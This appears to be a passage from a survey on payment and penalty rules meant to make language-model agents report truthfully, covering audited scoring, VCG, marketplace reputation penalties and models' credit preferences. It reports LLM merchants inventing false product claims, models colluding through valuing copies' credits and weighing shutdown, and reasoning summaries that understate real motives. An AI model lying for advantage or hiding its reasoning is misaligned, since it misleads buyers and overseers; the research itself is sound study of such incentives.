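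The coordinator audits each document with a fixed probability ε, whether or not it chose that document, and divides the payments for audited documents by ε. The average payment is then the same as if it had audited every document.

In the two-agent example, suppose the place is worth 1 and η = 1. If agent 1 lies and wins the place, it expects a credit of 0.60, because its document is relevant 60% of the time. It is charged 0.65, the value agent 2's document would have had according to agent 2's report. It also loses 0.01 in score, so lying leaves it 0.06 worse off overall. The credit and the charge combine as in VCG, and Zhou and colleagues prove that honesty is the unique best response, whatever the other agents report.

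Compensated scoring, which Craig Boutilier proposed in 2011, is a simpler rule that gives the same guarantee. The coordinator subtracts the benefit of being chosen and pays only the score. Agent 1 then loses 0.01 by lying, instead of 0.06. This still deters an agent that calculates perfectly, so the extra charge and credit matter only when agents or designers make mistakes.

The table shows what the models did when they had the payoff table.

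| Payment | Average distance between report and initial belief | Agents crossing the cutoff | Queries with the same choice as honest reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brier score without compensation | 0.325 | 75.3% | 0% |
| Compensated scoring | 0.007 | 2.1% | 92.5% |
| Audited pivot scoring | 0.014 | 0.8% | 85.5% |

Both compensated payments worked far better than the score alone, but the simpler one reproduced the honest choice more often. The test was easy because the models only had to find the largest number in a table. Zhou and colleagues did not test either compensated payment without the table, so the experiment does not show that models would respond to a description of the rule alone.

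The pivot payment's advantage appeared when the researchers added random noise to the calculated payoffs in simulations. Agents' reports then changed the coordinator's choice in 11.2% of cases under the pivot payment, compared with 18.6% under compensated scoring.

The coordinator can also misjudge how much an agent benefits from being chosen. Suppose it subtracts 0.95 when the true benefit is 1, which leaves the agent a gain of 0.05 from being chosen. If a rival's report is higher than the agent's belief by g, the agent loses g² by crossing the cutoff under compensated scoring and g + g² under the pivot payment. Lying therefore benefits the agent when g is below about 0.22 under compensated scoring, but only when g is below about 0.05 under the pivot payment. In simulations with no error, both rules reproduced the honest choice for every query. With a 5% error, the pivot payment did so for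 46.5% of queries and compensated scoring for about 15%.

Auditing less often also makes the payments riskier. With a 10% audit rate, the payments varied 15 times as much in the search task as with full auditing, and 30 times as much in a second task, diagnosing database faults. In more than half the cases, the coordinator audited nobody. The theorem assumes that agents care only about their average payment in the current round. It also doesn't cover collusion or agents that change their documents to win a place.

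Della Penna (2026), in *Beyond Self-Resolution*, gives a general reason to audit every document at the same rate. Advice should influence the decision, but it should not influence the result used to score it. Honesty remains the best choice if

γ > D + 2Lε′,

where γ is the expected payment an agent would lose by lying if it could not influence its own evaluation, and D is the most it could gain from changing the decision. L is how much the payment depends on the evaluation, and ε′ is how far the agent's report can shift the probabilities of different evaluations. Multiplying every payment by ten multiplies both γ and L by ten. Larger payments can therefore outweigh an agent's interest in the decision, but not its influence over its own evaluation. In truthful self-play, a message can change the action used to score it, whereas a random audit of a fixed document leaves no such opening.

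### Does VCG fail when values depend on the prompt?

VCG assumes that each agent has a value for every outcome. A language model may express different values under different prompts, and Guo's thesis *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) argues that VCG therefore fails. It states a theorem that, for any payment rule, there is an assignment of prompts under which truthful reporting is not a dominant strategy.

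In the proof, an agent prefers outcome X under its actual prompt but would prefer Y under another prompt. The agent reports the values it would have under the other prompt, and the planner switches from X to Y. Guo claims that this lie can be profitable.

An example shows where the proof goes wrong. Suppose the agent values X at 5 and Y at 3, and the others' combined values are 4 for X and 1 for Y. Under the other prompt, the agent would value X at 0 and Y at 4. If the agent reports honestly, the planner chooses X, with a total value of 9. If it falsely reports the values from the other prompt, Y looks better, by 5 to 4.

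| Agent's report | Outcome | Agent's value | Correct VCG charge | Surplus | Charge in Guo's proof | Surplus in Guo's proof |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | X | 5 | 0 | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| From the other prompt | Y | 3 | 3 | 0 | −3 | 6 |

The lie lowers the others' value by 3, so VCG charges the agent 3. Guo's formula gives this payment the opposite sign, but the proof still subtracts it from the agent's value. The agent therefore receives 3 for harming the others, which makes the lie profitable.

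With the correct sign, the lie cannot increase the agent's surplus in any such case. Let D be the agent's own loss when the outcome changes from X to Y, and let α be the others' loss according to their reports. The lie changes the agent's surplus by −(D + α), and D + α cannot be negative because the planner chose X as the outcome with the highest total value under the honest report. The usual VCG proof therefore still works once a prompt has fixed the agent's values, which contradicts the theorem.

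A badly written prompt can give an agent values that its owner does not hold, and VCG then elicits an honest report of the wrong values. But an owner who chooses a prompt is in effect choosing a report, so the same proof shows that the owner has a reason to write a prompt that reflects their real interests.

Guo instead recommends obviously strategy-proof mechanisms. At every choice an agent faces in these mechanisms, the worst result it could get from honesty is at least as good as the best it could get from dishonesty. There is a good case for them even without the theorem, because an agent may not realise that honesty is its best choice under VCG.

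The evidence on whether models realise this is limited. Albayaydh and Zhao (2026), in *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?*, ran 30 sealed-bid auctions with each of two Llama models. The bidder who valued the item most, at 90, won every auction. In that role, Llama 4 Scout bid exactly 90 every time, while Llama 3.1 8B did so only once, and its winning bids ranged from 75 to 100. The next-highest value was 65, so if the rivals bid close to their values, any bid in that range won the item at the same price. The inexact bids therefore show imprecision rather than an attempt to profit from lying.

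*Engineering Simplicity* (2026) tested models in a school-choice system where rejection by one school does not hurt a student's chances at the next. When the description included a short, direct statement of this, the average error fell from 4.2% to 0.2%.

### A penalty based on complaints

Audits and auctions do not help an online marketplace that cannot check its sellers' claims. Yang, Wang and colleagues (*Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth*, 2026) simulated such a marketplace with language model merchants that wrote their own product listings and could attract buyers by inventing features. The merchants ran on four models, none released after 2025. Even when the merchants were told to be honest, 63–80% of the claims they added under competitive pressure were false. Of six wordings of the instruction, only one that warned of complaints and lost reputation greatly reduced lying,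 and only in two of the models.

The marketplace sees only the share of buyers who complain, D. Some misled buyers never complain, and some satisfied ones do. Each merchant has a reputation r between 0 and 1, which affects its sales and recovers gradually. After each round, the marketplace lowers it by

c(1 + λr) · max(0, D − τ),

where c sets the overall strength of the penalty. The threshold τ forgives the complaints that an honest merchant would receive by mistake. In the simulations, it was about 7.5%. The factor 1 + λr makes penalties harsher for trusted merchants, because buyers examine their claims less and report fewer of their lies. Yang and colleagues set λ to about 3.6, so the most trusted merchant loses 4.6 times as much reputation for the same excess complaints as the least trusted. The marketplace cannot measure how much less often buyers report a trusted merchant's lies, so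 this number rests on an assumption.

Honest merchants kept all their sales under this rule, compared with 89% without the threshold and 91% under a constant penalty. But the threshold means that complete honesty is not quite the best response, because a merchant that calculated perfectly could lie just rarely enough to stay below it. Yang and colleagues estimate that such a merchant would mislead about 2% of buyers, or 12.5% if mistaken complaints were four times as common. When they told merchants to try this, the merchants misjudged the limit, lied far too often and lost their reputations.

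The penalty protected buyers mainly by reducing the sales of merchants that lied. It did little to make the merchants honest. When Yang and colleagues gave merchants with and without the penalty the same neutral reminder to review their work, the two groups lied almost equally often.

Lying fell sharply only when the program added a note after a merchant's reputation dropped. The note said that the merchant's last change was hurting its reputation and sales, and that the merchant should reverse it. Without a lasting reminder, merchants started lying again once their reputations recovered. The share of false claims was lower among merchants with a lasting reminder than among those that faced no penalty and received the neutral reminder. The difference was 0.57 and 0.62 in the two models that lied most, and 0.17 and 0.34 in the other two.

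Yang and colleagues conclude that the merchants became honest out of self-interest. The note doesn't mention honesty, but it contains instructions for the merchant, so the merchants may have just been following them. In another test, the prompt in every round included an explanation that false claims lead to complaints and lost sales. Under the penalty, merchants often repeated this reasoning, yet about half of their added claims were false. Explaining the incentive was therefore less effective here than in the school-choice system.

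### Whether models want the payment

An agent may understand a payment rule and still care about things other than payment. Perrault and Wilder (2026), in *Identity, Incentives, and Cooperative Behavior for AI*, placed models in a simulated economy where they earned credits by completing tasks. Each model paid 10 credits per round for its computing, and the simulation shut it down if its balance fell below zero. Other things being equal, the models chose more credits over fewer, but they gave up some credits to do tasks they preferred. GPT-5.6 Sol preferred routine data annotation to tutoring, and Claude Fable 5.1 preferred a varied mix of tasks.

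A preference like this can undermine the payments for confidence reports. The coordinator has not subtracted the benefit an agent gets from being chosen for work it likes, so that agent may overstate its confidence, while an agent that dislikes the work may understate its confidence. In the earlier example, an unseen benefit of 0.05 made some lies profitable. Perrault and Wilder do not report how many credits the models gave up, so a designer cannot use their results to correct the payments.

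The models also valued other agents' credits. In the basic setting, Claude Fable 5.1 valued credits for nearly every other agent as highly as its own. GPT-5.6 Sol did so only for agents described as its continuation, as a copy of it or as having similar goals.

Any scheme based on transfers is weaker when agents value each other's credits. If an agent values another's credits at a fraction w of its own, giving the other agent β counts as a loss of only (1 − w)β. At w = 1, the transfer has no effect on its choices, so a peer-prediction bonus that sums to zero across agents would give it no reason to be honest. Such an agent also has less reason to lie for its own gain, but it might have other motives. Claude Fable 5.1, for example, was more willing to let another agent shut down when the prompt described that agent as spending its spare credits on video games.

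These preferences depended on how the researchers described the situation. When they wrote in the prompt that the simulation was part of training and that each model's reward was its own average credits, GPT-5.6 Sol became much less willing to give up credits for others, which brought it close to a self-interested learner. Perrault and Wilder caution that current models' preferences are unclear, and that results from such an obviously artificial setting may not predict behaviour elsewhere.

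A model's explanations may not settle the question either. When told that future partners would see its choices, GPT-5.6 Sol became more generous, but its reasoning summaries often understated or omitted concern for its reputation. A designer would have to vary the payments and observe the agents' choices, using the wording the agents will see in practice.
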